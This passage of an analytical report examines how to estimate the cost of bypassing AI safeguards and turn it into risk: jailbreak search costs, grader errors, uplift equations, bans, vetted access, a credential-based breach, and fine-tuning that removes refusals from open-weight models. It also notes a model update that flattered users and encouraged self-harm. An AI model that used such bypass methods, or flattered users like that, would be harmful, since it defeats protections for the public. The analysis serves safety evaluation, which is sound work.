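If the attacker gives each of 334 candidates the full 103 attempts, he makes about 34,400 attempts, so the published total of $14,200 implies a price of 41 cents per attempt. That is too high for Grok. The first round of the random search alone took 40,000 attempts on Grok (1,000 candidates, eight requests, five fields), and the whole search cost about $3,650, so an attempt cost at most 9 cents. At that price, the floor for Grok in biology would be at most about $3,100. The same reasoning gives at most $4,300 for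 Gemini. FAR.AI probably applied a single price to every empty combination, perhaps that of an expensive model.

The floor also seems to ignore screening. If a model blocks almost every attempt, an attacker who screens would drop nearly every candidate after eight attempts. Going through 334 candidates would then take only about 2,700 attempts, costing about $1,100 at 41 cents per attempt. Yet FAR.AI gives the same $14,200 whether or not the attacker screens. When the team varied the amount of screening, its typical estimate for Gemini ranged from $285 to $3,300, while the floor stayed between $13,900 and $14,200.

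These reconstructions could be wrong, and FAR.AI may have had a good reason for its choice, but a developer should not cite $14,200 as a measurement. The number of candidates is a safer basis for comparison because it doesn't depend on prices or screening. On Grok, 63 of 1,000 random candidates were universal jailbreaks, and on Claude or GPT the true rate is probably below 3 in 1,000. The search supports a gap of at least about twentyfold, rather than the "more than a hundredfold" that FAR.AI announced. The real gap could be larger than either figure, since nobody knows how far below 3 in 1,000 the rate is.

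### The graders missed about a quarter of the successes

FAR.AI used AI graders to judge whether each attempt had worked. To check the graders, five of its red-teamers labelled 600 answers by hand. After reviewing the disagreements, the team concluded that the graders had missed 58 of 246 real successes (23.6%) and counted 8 of 354 failures as successes (2.3%). Most of the errors therefore made the safeguards look stronger than they were.

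Missed successes could greatly lower the count of universal jailbreaks, because a jailbreak has to score 75% to count. If the graders missed 23.6% of successes at random, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to pass. In biology, the graders missed 20 of 60 successes. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67% on average and would usually fail.

This may partly explain why FAR.AI found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models, but it is unlikely to be the whole reason. The graders' misses were probably not random, and the expert-guided search found ten universal biology jailbreaks for an older model, Grok 4.3. The companies also guard biology closely. When FAR.AI sent the biology requests without a jailbreak, filters at all four companies blocked at least 80% of them before the model wrote anything.

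The graders' miss rate on the best-defended models is unknown, because the hand-labelled answers from those models included no real successes to miss. There were 200 of these answers, chosen at random from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The absence of successes is mildly reassuring, since by the rule of three it implies, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1.5% of such answers were successes.

### What the dollar figure leaves out

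*Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with FAR.AI's chief executive, describes the cost as API credits, the fees a company charges for running its model. Timm and colleagues write that, for an attacker without FAR.AI's tools, the estimate shows which models are harder to jailbreak but not what a jailbreak would cost.

The missing costs may be most of the total. Suppose an attacker spends $200 on fees and 120 hours writing software to combine techniques and grade the answers. If he values his time at $25 an hour, his total cost is $3,200, and fees are about 6% of that. He may also have to replace banned accounts. Sometimes the attacker does not pay the fees. In the email challenge, the assistant's owner paid the $500 bill for processing the attacks.

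### Hours, bounties and other measures

An estimate based on expert hours includes the labour that API fees leave out. The UK institute took six hours to develop its universal cyber jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which would cost $1,800 at an assumed rate of $300 an hour. FAR.AI's search later found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had updated the safeguards in the meantime, so the results do not strictly conflict, but a random search is weak evidence of what an expert could do for the same money.

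Hours are also misleading because they often leave out the time spent building tools, and because a novice can't buy an expert's hours unless the expert is willing to work for him. Reported times tend to count only the people who succeeded. For example, Anthropic's average of 27 hours for a jailbreak that answered all eight questions leaves out the participants who found nothing, so someone starting a search should expect to need more.

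A bounty is a price somebody has accepted for real work, and people who try for it have to allow for the risk of failure. But the developer sets the prize, so its size may reflect the developer's budget more than the difficulty of the jailbreak. An unclaimed prize of $35,000 could mean that the safeguard is strong or that few capable people tried. A claimed prize may overstate the cost, because the finder might have settled for less. Schechter's method addresses this overstatement by raising the reward until somebody claims it.

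Bounties can also understate what the work would cost an attacker. Anthropic's first bounty paid an average of $20 an hour. Many participants could have earned far more elsewhere, so they were probably working partly for interest or credit. If their time was worth $100 an hour, the work was worth about five times what Anthropic paid. A criminal hiring the same people would have to pay them what their time is worth, plus extra for the risk of prison.

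Other testers don't estimate prices. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that one attempt gets past the safeguards, and covers newer models than FAR.AI tested. For chemical misuse, the chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need on average about 71 attempts on the first model and 18 on the second to get one harmful answer. But this measure doesn't show whether a successful attack would work on a different question, which matters to someone who needs dozens of answers.

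The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has proposed grades instead. Under its draft framework of November 2026, which covers cyberattacks, an assessor scores a jailbreak from zero to three for how easy it is to discover. The assessor also scores how easy it is to use, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, and how much it adds to what an attacker could do by other means, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. That last score matters most in the final rating, and it has no equivalent in FAR.AI's dollar figure. Anthropic had earlier published its own draft severity framework when it restored access to Claude Fable 5. Grades help a company decide which jailbreak to fix first, but nobody can compare a score of two with a budget of $5,000. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and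 advises against relying on its draft before then.

A developer making a claim about a novice with $5,000 and 200 hours should report money and hours separately, because the novice could run out of either first. It should also list the tools and information its testers started with, and estimate what the novice would have to spend to get them.

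## Turn the cost of a bypass into an estimate of risk

Suppose a red team finds that a novice would need 100 hours to get past a model's safeguards. The developer still can't tell whether the release is safe, because the risk also depends on how many people try to cause harm, how long they persist, how much the model helps them and how much harm a success would cause. Clymer and colleagues combine these quantities in an "uplift model", which converts the time a bypass takes into expected harm per year. According to the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary of their paper, the purpose is to establish what developers need to measure about a safeguard and what value of that measure corresponds to a given level of risk.

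The uplift model measures a bypass in hours of the adversary's time, so a developer with an estimate in dollars has to convert it, for example by treating a $200 bypass as eight hours' work for someone who earns $25 an hour.

### What the developer has to estimate

Experts on the threat supply most of the inputs. They estimate how many attempts novices make each year, how much harm a successful attempt does, and how long different novices would keep trying. They also estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds after a given amount of time, first for someone with no AI model and then, using capability test results, for someone whose model refuses nothing.

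The red team measures how much time the safeguards add. Each tester works through a set of harmful requests that represents the whole project, and the developer records how many have been answered after each hour. Each answer scores between 0, for no help, and 1, for as much help as the model gives without safeguards. The developer then combines the testers' curves of answers over time and extends them beyond the longest period tested.

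Testers who kept losing their accounts to bans would have little time left to find jailbreaks, so the developer lets them continue, but tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their record. A second team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't use.

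Daily retraining also complicates testing, because a real novice who finds a universal jailbreak might get only a few useful answers before the next update blocks it, while a tester could get through the whole list in an afternoon. In the paper's example, the developer updates the safeguards after every three answered requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. Its experts think a novice could use at most three answers a day.

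### The equations

Let *a* be the number of attempts per year and *D* the harm per success. Let *f*(*t*) describe how adversaries differ in the time *t* they will spend, and let *p*₀(*t*) be the chance of success after time *t* without the model. The expected harm per year without the model is

*R*₀ = *aD* ∫ *p*₀(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The integral is the average chance of success across all adversaries, given how long each will keep going. If *p*₂(*t*) is the chance of success with the safeguarded model, the expected harm is

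*R*₂ = *aD* ∫ *p*₂(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

and the uplift is the difference, *U* = *R*₂ − *R*₀. The first equation must use the curve for someone with no model. If a developer put in the curve for the unguarded model by mistake, *U* would never be positive, and every safeguarded model would seem harmless.

To find *p*₂, the developer starts with *p*₁, the curve for the unguarded model, and shifts it later. Suppose a novice makes *Q* requests a month, so that *r* requests take him *r*/*Q* months, and suppose that getting those *r* requests past the safeguards takes a further *E*(*r*) months. Then

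*p*₂(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*₁(*r*/*Q*).

Someone who bypasses the safeguards ends up with the same chance of success as he would have had with the unguarded model, only later. In this risk model, safeguards reduce harm because some people lose patience and give up before they manage a bypass.

### Pay once or pay every time

An example with invented numbers shows how much the risk estimate depends on *E*(*r*). Novices make 10 attempts a year, and each success does 1,000 units of harm. Of the novices, 60% give up after one month, 30% after six months and 10% after 24 months. Each month of work adds 0.05 percentage points to the chance of success without the model, and 0.2 points with the model when it has no safeguards.

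The average attempt lasts 4.8 months, so the expected harm is 10 × 1,000 × 0.0005 × 4.8 = 24 units a year without the model and 96 with it. One possible safeguard makes every request take twice as long, so *E*(*r*) = *r*/*Q*. Another delays the user by a month at the start and adds no delay afterwards, so *E*(*r*) is one month however many requests follow.

| | Harm from 1-month novices | From 6-month novices | From 24-month novices | Total per year |
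|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 3 | 9 | 12 | 24 |
| Unguarded model | 12 | 36 | 48 | 96 |
| Safeguard that doubles the time for every request | 6 | 18 | 24 | 48 |
| Safeguard that costs one month, once | 3 | 30 | 46 | 79 |

The one-month delay leaves people who have only a month no better off than they would be without the model. It barely affects people who will work for two years, and they account for most of the remaining harm. The safeguard that doubles the time halves everyone's progress, however long they work.

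The comparison is a little unfair because doubling also delays the adversary longer in total, by an average of 2.4 months per attempt. But a single delay of 2.4 months would still leave about 68 units of harm, and it would have to last six months to match the 48 units.

This is why universal jailbreaks matter so much. A person who finds one does the work once and can then use the model almost freely. The successful participants in one of Anthropic's bounties took an average of 27 hours to find theirs, or about a sixth of a working month. If a novice could do the same, and the jailbreak kept working, the harm in this example would fall only from 96 to about 93. Most of the protection would have to come from measures, such as bans and frequent retraining, that make him work to get around the safeguards again.

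A developer can also start with the most uplift it will accept and calculate how much delay its safeguards must cause. If the limit is 30 units, which means total harm of no more than 54, the safeguards must increase the time for each request by nearly 80% or impose a single delay of just over four months. The developer can give the red team either figure as a target before testing starts.

The figure of 79 includes a correction to the equations. Without it, the total is 76, because the equations assume that the one-month novices spend their whole month on the bypass and so have no chance of success. Those novices could instead ignore the model and work without it. For a strong enough safeguard, the uncorrected equations would give a negative uplift, meaning that the model reduced risk by wasting criminals' time. That may occasionally happen, but a developer should not take credit for it.

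### The claims around the number

The calculation covers only part of the argument for release. Clymer and colleagues set out the rest as a tree, in which each claim rests on the claims indented below it. Italics mark the evidence their hypothetical developer offers.

- The model does not raise the risk above the threshold.
  - It could do so only by helping novices along one pathway. *Experts' reading of capability tests.*
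  - While the safeguards and procedures are in place, help along that pathway keeps the risk below the threshold.
    - The developer will fix or restrict a dangerous deployment within a month. *Written procedures.*
    - The evaluations do not understate the risk over the coming month.
      - The test requests represent what novices would ask. *Expert judgement.*
      - The safeguards under test are no stronger than those in use. *Only the retraining schedule differs, and experts judge that this doesn't matter.*
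      - The testers are more capable than novices and have good reason to succeed. *Hiring, pay and access.*
      - The model behaves in tests as it does in use. *Arguments that deception or tampering is implausible.*
      - The estimated cost of a ban is not too high. *A second red team and expert judgement.*
      - The uplift model does not understate the current risk. *Expert judgement.*
      - It does not understate the risk if the safeguards suddenly fail. *Expert judgement of a simulation.*
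    - The resulting estimate is below the threshold. *The output of the uplift model.*
  - The safeguards will stay in place. *The developer's commitments, and a judgement that no outsider is likely to be able and willing to remove them.*

The tree has 11 claims with no subclaims beneath them. Expert judgement is the only support for four of these and part of the support for two more. Most of the engineering evidence concerns the red team and the bans.

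A critic can use the tree to identify which claim has failed. For instance, when OpenAI gave the UK institute a wrongly configured version of GPT-5.5's updated safeguards, nobody outside could confirm that the tested safeguards matched those in use. If someone stole the weights, the claim that the safeguards will stay in place would fail.

The length of the tree is also a weakness. If each of the 11 claims had a 95% chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all of them were true would be

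0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.57.

The release might still be safe if one claim failed, because caution elsewhere in the argument could make up for it. But a reader who finds each step convincing may be too confident in the conclusion.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a related failure that safety engineers call "paper safety", in which a badly made safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves what the organisation had already decided. The paper does not accuse AI researchers of intending this, but it recommends that developers collate evidence about risk throughout development instead of writing a justification at the end. A developer could show that it had done so by publishing earlier versions of the tree in which some claims failed.

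### Six assumptions, and how they fail

The uplift model depends on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues concede that some are false, but say a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. Some assumptions are easier to make conservative than others.

One problem is the two-week minimum for an attempt. A developer worried about fast cyberattacks can't fix this by changing the number, because the time curve and the month allowed for fixing a deployment are of little use if an attack takes an afternoon.

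The estimate assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, but a helpful model might encourage more people to try. RAND's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* models how falling costs give more actors a reason to acquire a capability. Suppose the safeguarded model in the example attracts five extra attempts a year. Under the safeguard that doubles the time, harm rises from 48 to 72, and uplift from 24 to 48. A 50% increase in attempts doubles the uplift because the extra people would have done nothing without the model. A developer can allow for this by assuming a high number of attempts once the model is available. If it also uses that number for the world without the model, the two increases will partly cancel.

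Attempts are also assumed to be independent. If they merely tend to succeed or fail together, the average harm doesn't change, but years with several disasters become more likely. If one novice teaches another or sells him a jailbreak, the average harm changes too, because the second novice avoids the delay that the red team measured.

Another assumption is that the model affects risk only by changing how much time success takes. A model might instead help someone do more damage with a successful attack, or do something that no amount of unaided work would achieve. The calculation would miss the first effect because the harm per success, *D*, is the same in both equations. Developers could use a larger *D* for the world with the model, but Clymer and colleagues' equations do not.

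One assumption is that novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unguarded model. A sensible adversary would use a bypass only for answers he can't get elsewhere. Suppose he can find four fifths of the answers in textbooks just as quickly. A safeguard that doubles the time for each request would then add 20% to his total time instead of 100%, and expected harm would be 80 units rather than 48. Of the six assumptions, this one may be the most likely to make the safeguards look more effective than they are. A red team could test it by letting its members use any other source and recording how long the whole project takes.

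Finally, the novice makes a fixed number of requests a day and gains nothing from making more. Clymer and colleagues advise choosing a number high enough to be an upper bound for every stage of the project. Three a day might be high enough for someone who spends the rest of his time in a laboratory, but not for someone running a software agent that can use hundreds of answers in an hour. Daily retraining would also do much less to stop the person running the agent.

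### What a laboratory trial found

The curves *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the hardest inputs to measure, because nobody can let volunteers try to build a weapon. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that AI safety research should still study human users and measure how much more harm they could do with a model than with conventional tools. Tests of the model alone can't show this, since a user may fail to ask the right question or to follow the answer correctly.

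*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in biology. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial is evidence about the unguarded curve, *p*₁.

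Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. They also got further through the procedures. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a higher share of people with AI completed the step.

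Because there were few successes, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance. These figures make a large benefit unlikely, but a modest one is quite possible, and they don't rule out a small disadvantage.

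The invented example assumed that the model multiplied the success rate by four. If the multiplier were 1.42, the unguarded model would cause an uplift of 10 units rather than 72, and a developer with a limit of 30 could release it without safeguards. At the top of the trial's interval, the uplift would be 39 and the developer could not release it without safeguards, so the same trial is compatible with opposite decisions.

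The trial was too small for the question because the tasks proved much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, so a finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that AI made no difference.

It is also uncertain how far the result applies outside the trial. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one project. They had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. More skilful users might have gained more, as might users of the much stronger models released since. Hong and colleagues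 warn against treating their estimate as the worst case. The uplift model also requires success rates for many lengths of effort, but the trial supplies them for only one, eight weeks.

### Experts' guesses as inputs

Where there are no trials, developers have to ask people for estimates. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% when the experts assumed several hypothetical AI abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. If each epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, expected deaths would rise from 300 a year to 1,500.

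These answers combine the number of attempts, the chance of success and part of the harm in one figure, so nobody can tell which of them the experts expected to change. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* breaks the problem into parts and converts the results of capability tests into risk, using a simple model that draws on historical cases, experts' estimates and the rates of comparable events. This makes disagreements easier to locate, though the experts may know no more about the parts than about the whole.

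The laboratory trial offered a rare chance to check such guesses. Before the results came out, experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, forecast that 12% of participants without AI and 27% of those with it would complete the core tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that the superforecasters were more accurate than the specialists in biosecurity or virology. One trial can't settle who makes better forecasts in general, but the result gives some reason to doubt a safety case that relies so heavily on specialists' judgement.

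The same forecasters cast doubt on a central step in the uplift model, in which five times the chance of success produces five times the harm. They predicted that if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double. They may have assumed that novices are responsible for only part of the risk. If novices caused a quarter of it, multiplying their share by five would double the total (0.25 × 5 + 0.75 = 2). They may also have thought that a novice who succeeds in a supervised laboratory has overcome only some of the obstacles to causing an outbreak. In either case, a developer shouldn't multiply a national or global risk estimate by the result of a novice trial.

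### Whether a jailbroken model gets worse

The equations assume that a novice who gets past the safeguards can then use the full ability of the unguarded model. If jailbreaks make the model less capable, the real risk is lower than estimated. Researchers call this loss of capability the "jailbreak tax", and two studies have conflicting findings on whether better models lose less.

Answers to questions about weapons are difficult to check, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse harmless questions about mathematics and biology instead. They then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get past the refusals and counted the correct answers. Some jailbreaks reduced accuracy by up to 92%, while others barely reduced it. How often a jailbreak got an answer poorly predicted whether the answer was right. The researchers also compared small, medium and large versions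 of Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that the more capable versions lost no less accuracy.

A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic found the opposite. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), they tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using multiple-choice tests of biology and scientific reasoning. The jailbreaks lowered the score of the weakest model, Haiku 4.5, by an average of 33.1%, and that of the strongest, Opus 4.6 with its longest reasoning, by 7.7%. The most effective attack lowered the strongest model's score by only 2% and got past Anthropic's classifiers on 92% to 100% of a small set of harmful biology requests.

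The methods differed enough to explain much of the disagreement. Most of the jailbreaks in the later study came from experienced attackers, whereas Nikolić and colleagues used published academic methods. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten wordings of each question and kept the best score, as a determined adversary would. The models they tested were newer and more capable than any version of Llama 3.1, and models may get better at handling convoluted requests only above a certain level of capability. The later study covers only one company's models, but its conclusion goes against that company's interest, because the company could have used a large loss of performance to argue that its products were safer.

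In the example with a single one-month delay, expected harm was 79 units. If a jailbreak removed 33.1% of the extra help that the model gives, harm would be about 60 units, and if it removed 7.7%, harm would be about 75. These estimates treat a lower test score as an equal loss of practical help, which is only a rough guide. A developer that relied on the figure for an older model would claim much more protection than its newest one provides.

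The loss may be greater in long projects. In a preliminary test in which Opus 4.6 had to carry out a task instead of answering questions, some of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by an average of 40%. The models also lost more on questions that required reasoning than on those that required recall. A weapons project needs both, so multiple-choice tests may understate the loss. Zhu and colleagues still advise developers not to rely on a meaningful loss in a safety case. This is sound because an attacker will choose the jailbreak that reduces performance the least, and a developer who wants to count the loss in a safety case can measure it on the actual model.

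### False precision

One objection to the uplift model is that it turns guesses into a number that looks like a measurement. In the example, the safeguard that doubles the time had an uplift of 24 units, under the limit of 30. But suppose the number of attempts, the harm per success and the underlying success rate could each be three times too high or too low. If all three were wrong in the same direction, the true uplift could be as low as about 1 or as high as about 650.

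Errors will usually offset each other to some extent. If they are independent and lognormal, and each factor of three marks the ends of a 90% range, the 90% range for uplift is about 4 to 160. But the average is about 47, nearly twice the original estimate and well over the limit, because harm can't fall below zero but can be far greater than estimated. A developer that uses only its best guess for each input may therefore approve a release that it should have rejected given its own uncertainty.

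*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) avoids this error. It has experts give a range for each input, then draws thousands of random values from those ranges and calculates the risk for each draw, which produces a distribution instead of a single number. But the ranges are still guesses, and sometimes there are not enough experts to make them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the effect of AI on several kinds of cyberattack, but it used human experts to estimate AI's contribution to only one of them, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. For the others, it used language models in place of experts.

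That paper also questions whether expected harm is the right quantity to estimate. Rare catastrophes may account for much of the expected harm, and decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm will exceed some amount. One death a year and a 1-in-100,000 annual chance of 100,000 deaths have the same expected value, but few governments would treat them the same way.

Clymer and colleagues accept much of this. They call theirs a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and advise caution wherever a safety case is sensitive to the model's details. But they argue that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. A developer who refuses to estimate the number of attempts still has to decide whether to release, and will rely on an unwritten assumption about that number. They also warn against making every input as pessimistic as possible, since evaluations that always raise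 the alarm would burden companies unnecessarily.

The reply is strongest for comparisons. When a developer compares two safeguards or calculates a percentage change in risk, the number of attempts and the harm per success cancel out, as long as the model changes neither. Doubling the time for every request reduces risk more than a single month's delay does, whether there are 10 attempts a year or 10,000. The reply is much weaker when a developer claims to be under an absolute limit. No one can count would-be terrorists accurately enough to distinguish 10 attempts a year from 13, and in the example that difference would raise the uplift from 24 units to 31, above the limit of 30.

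## Check the limits on who can use the model

The number of attempts is hard to estimate, but a developer can lower it by restricting who can use the model. The developer can check users' identities, ban accounts, reserve some functions for vetted users or keep the weights private. A developer whose claim relies on these limits has to show how hard it would be for an adversary to qualify for access, borrow it or steal it.

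### Identity checks and bans

An identity check does little to stop a person with a clean record, because he can use his own name. It adds the risk that the police will later trace his requests, but that deters only people who fear punishment. A person the developer has already banned needs somebody else's identity, so the check adds only the cost of borrowing or forging one.

Clymer and colleagues' second red team measures part of this by trying to open new accounts. It should also test accounts that someone else has opened, since most checks happen at sign-up, before any misuse. An identity check on the subscriptions that Boko Haram's AI units received would have vetted whoever opened the accounts, not the fighters who sent the questions.

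What bans cost an adversary depends on the price of a new account. If he makes *m* attempts, a share *b* of them lead to a ban, and a new account costs *k*, he will spend about

*m* × *b* × *k*

on accounts. Suppose that finding a bypass takes 500 attempts and 2% of them lead to a ban. He loses ten accounts. At $5 each, that is only $50, but if identity checks raise the price of an account to $300, he pays $3,000. The developer can measure *b* by having testers work through ordinary accounts with the bans switched on, and *k* by paying testers to replace the accounts they lose.

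Bans are weak against someone who arrives with a finished jailbreak. He may need only ten attempts, which by the same formula gives an expected cost of $60. Bans therefore make it much more expensive to find a bypass than to use one. They also take effect only after the developer notices the misuse, and Anthropic's investigation of the Chinese espionage group took about ten days.

### Vetted users

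A vetted-user programme admits only users the developer has approved. OpenAI uses one for the most advanced security work GPT-6 Astra can do. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its cyber abilities. Jungco (2026) reports in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* that the company shared it with a small group of partners, including Apple and Goldman Sachs.

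Outsiders gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model on the day of the announcement. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) describes them as a handful of people in a private online forum. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that they used the credentials of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors, and that Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration. Fortune (2026) reports that they guessed where the model was, partly from information that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup. The group kept using the model, though apparently not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems.

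No report says that the group paid anything. It had a member with inside access, which most adversaries lack, so the case doesn't give a price that would apply to others. It does show that the strength of a programme depends on everyone who holds a credential, including people whom the developer does not employ. Suppose each of them has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of sharing or losing it. With 50 such people, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 5%. With 2,000 it is

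1 − 0.999^2000 ≈ 0.86.

A developer can test a programme by sending in applicants with false credentials and, with its partners' permission, by trying to trick their staff into giving up passwords. It should also measure how quickly its monitors detect a stranger using a genuine account. Anthropic's statement referred to "a report claiming unauthorized access", so the company may have learned of the group from outside. In its public claim for Astra, OpenAI covers hijacked trusted accounts but doesn't say how hard it would be to hijack one.

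### Withheld weights

If a developer withholds a model's weights, an adversary must either use the model on the developer's servers or steal a copy. How hard it is to steal a copy depends on the developer's computer security, which specialists can test by trying to break in with the budget, team and time that RAND describes for one of its five levels of attacker. The protection fails completely if a single thief or disloyal employee gets a copy out, and it loses most of its value if another developer publishes an equally capable model.

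Withholding the weights also keeps the other safeguards working. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that the developer of a closed model can monitor its use, patch it or withdraw it. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

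The developer of an open-weight model can therefore argue only that the model lacks the dangerous ability even after an adversary has altered it, or that its safeguards will survive the alteration.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI relied on the model's lack of ability when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asks whether an adversary could raise the larger model to High capability by fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples), and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

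In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's own training methods to modify the model as an adversary might. They assumed the adversary was an expert team with at least $1 million to spend on computing but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They easily trained the model to stop refusing requests. They then trained one version on biology, with expert material and a web browser, and another on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

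OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below High. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four outside tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an existing open-weight model. No version of gpt-oss beat o3 at hacking, and no model completed a simulated network attack without hints. OpenAI's safety group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High.

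This is much stronger evidence than a refusal rate. The assumed budget was more than 30 times that of Clymer and colleagues' novice, and the researchers attacked the model in the form an adversary would use. They gave the extra training only to their own model, so the existing open models were probably closer to it than the scores suggest. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used small training sets and simple tools, and that an adversary might gain more by training the model on the hazardous material OpenAI had filtered out.

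A bigger weakness is that the test measured only what OpenAI could get out of the model in 2025. People will still have the weights when training methods are better and computing is cheaper. OpenAI can repeat the test, but it can't recall the model if the result is bad. The margin was also narrow, since OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent as High only weeks earlier.

### Models that never learned the material

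OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology data used to train gpt-oss, with no clear effect on its biology scores. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered their training data much more thoroughly in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, or fragments of text. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, or 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training.

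The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons, and no worse on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, in about 10,000 steps. Previous protections, which developers added after the main training, had usually failed within several hundred steps. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning for more than ten times as long as the best of these.

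Filtered models still did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. A further method, which disrupts a model's internal handling of dangerous subjects, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and helpful passages together. An adversary who can supply the right passage could also read it, so the model's help may be worth less.

The computing for such an attack is cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one of O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning runs cost about $50. They read the reported 17 hours on two chips as the total for all four runs. If each run took 17 hours, it cost about $170, which a novice could still afford.

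O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many, because anyone equipped to run 100 could run thousands more. They think good data may be the real obstacle. The collection that supplied their questions and fine-tuning text cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material might be harder to assemble. But, as with a shared jailbreak, only the first adversary has to pay for the data, and no patch will stop copies of the altered model from working. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

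### Whether the protection lasts

Later studies agree that filtering training data is harder to undo than methods that suppress knowledge after training, but they disagree about whether it is robust enough to matter. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found filtering up to ten times more robust than one suppression method in models with 1.8 billion parameters.

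Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK institute, tested filtering on models that process protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data, which made the models worse at tasks involving viruses but not at others. Fine-tuning the models on the missing sequences restored the lost performance. This cost more for larger models, but only $47 to $79 for the largest, which had 3 billion parameters. Filtering delays an adversary very little if the missing data are easy to obtain.

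In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) questioned whether missing knowledge had made the Deep Ignorance models resistant to tampering. They changed the filtered model in a way that took little compute and did not affect its answers, then fine-tuned it briefly. It learned the training questions about as well as the unfiltered model did (69.3% correct against 68.9%). Without the change, it reached 58.5%. They conclude that filtering may give little or no resistance.

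The results on new questions are less decisive. The unfiltered model scored 60.0%, the filtered model 45.3%, and the filtered model with the change 54.0%. The change removed more than half of the gap, but the experiment had only three runs of each kind. Still, a developer can't assume that an adversary will attack the model in its released form.

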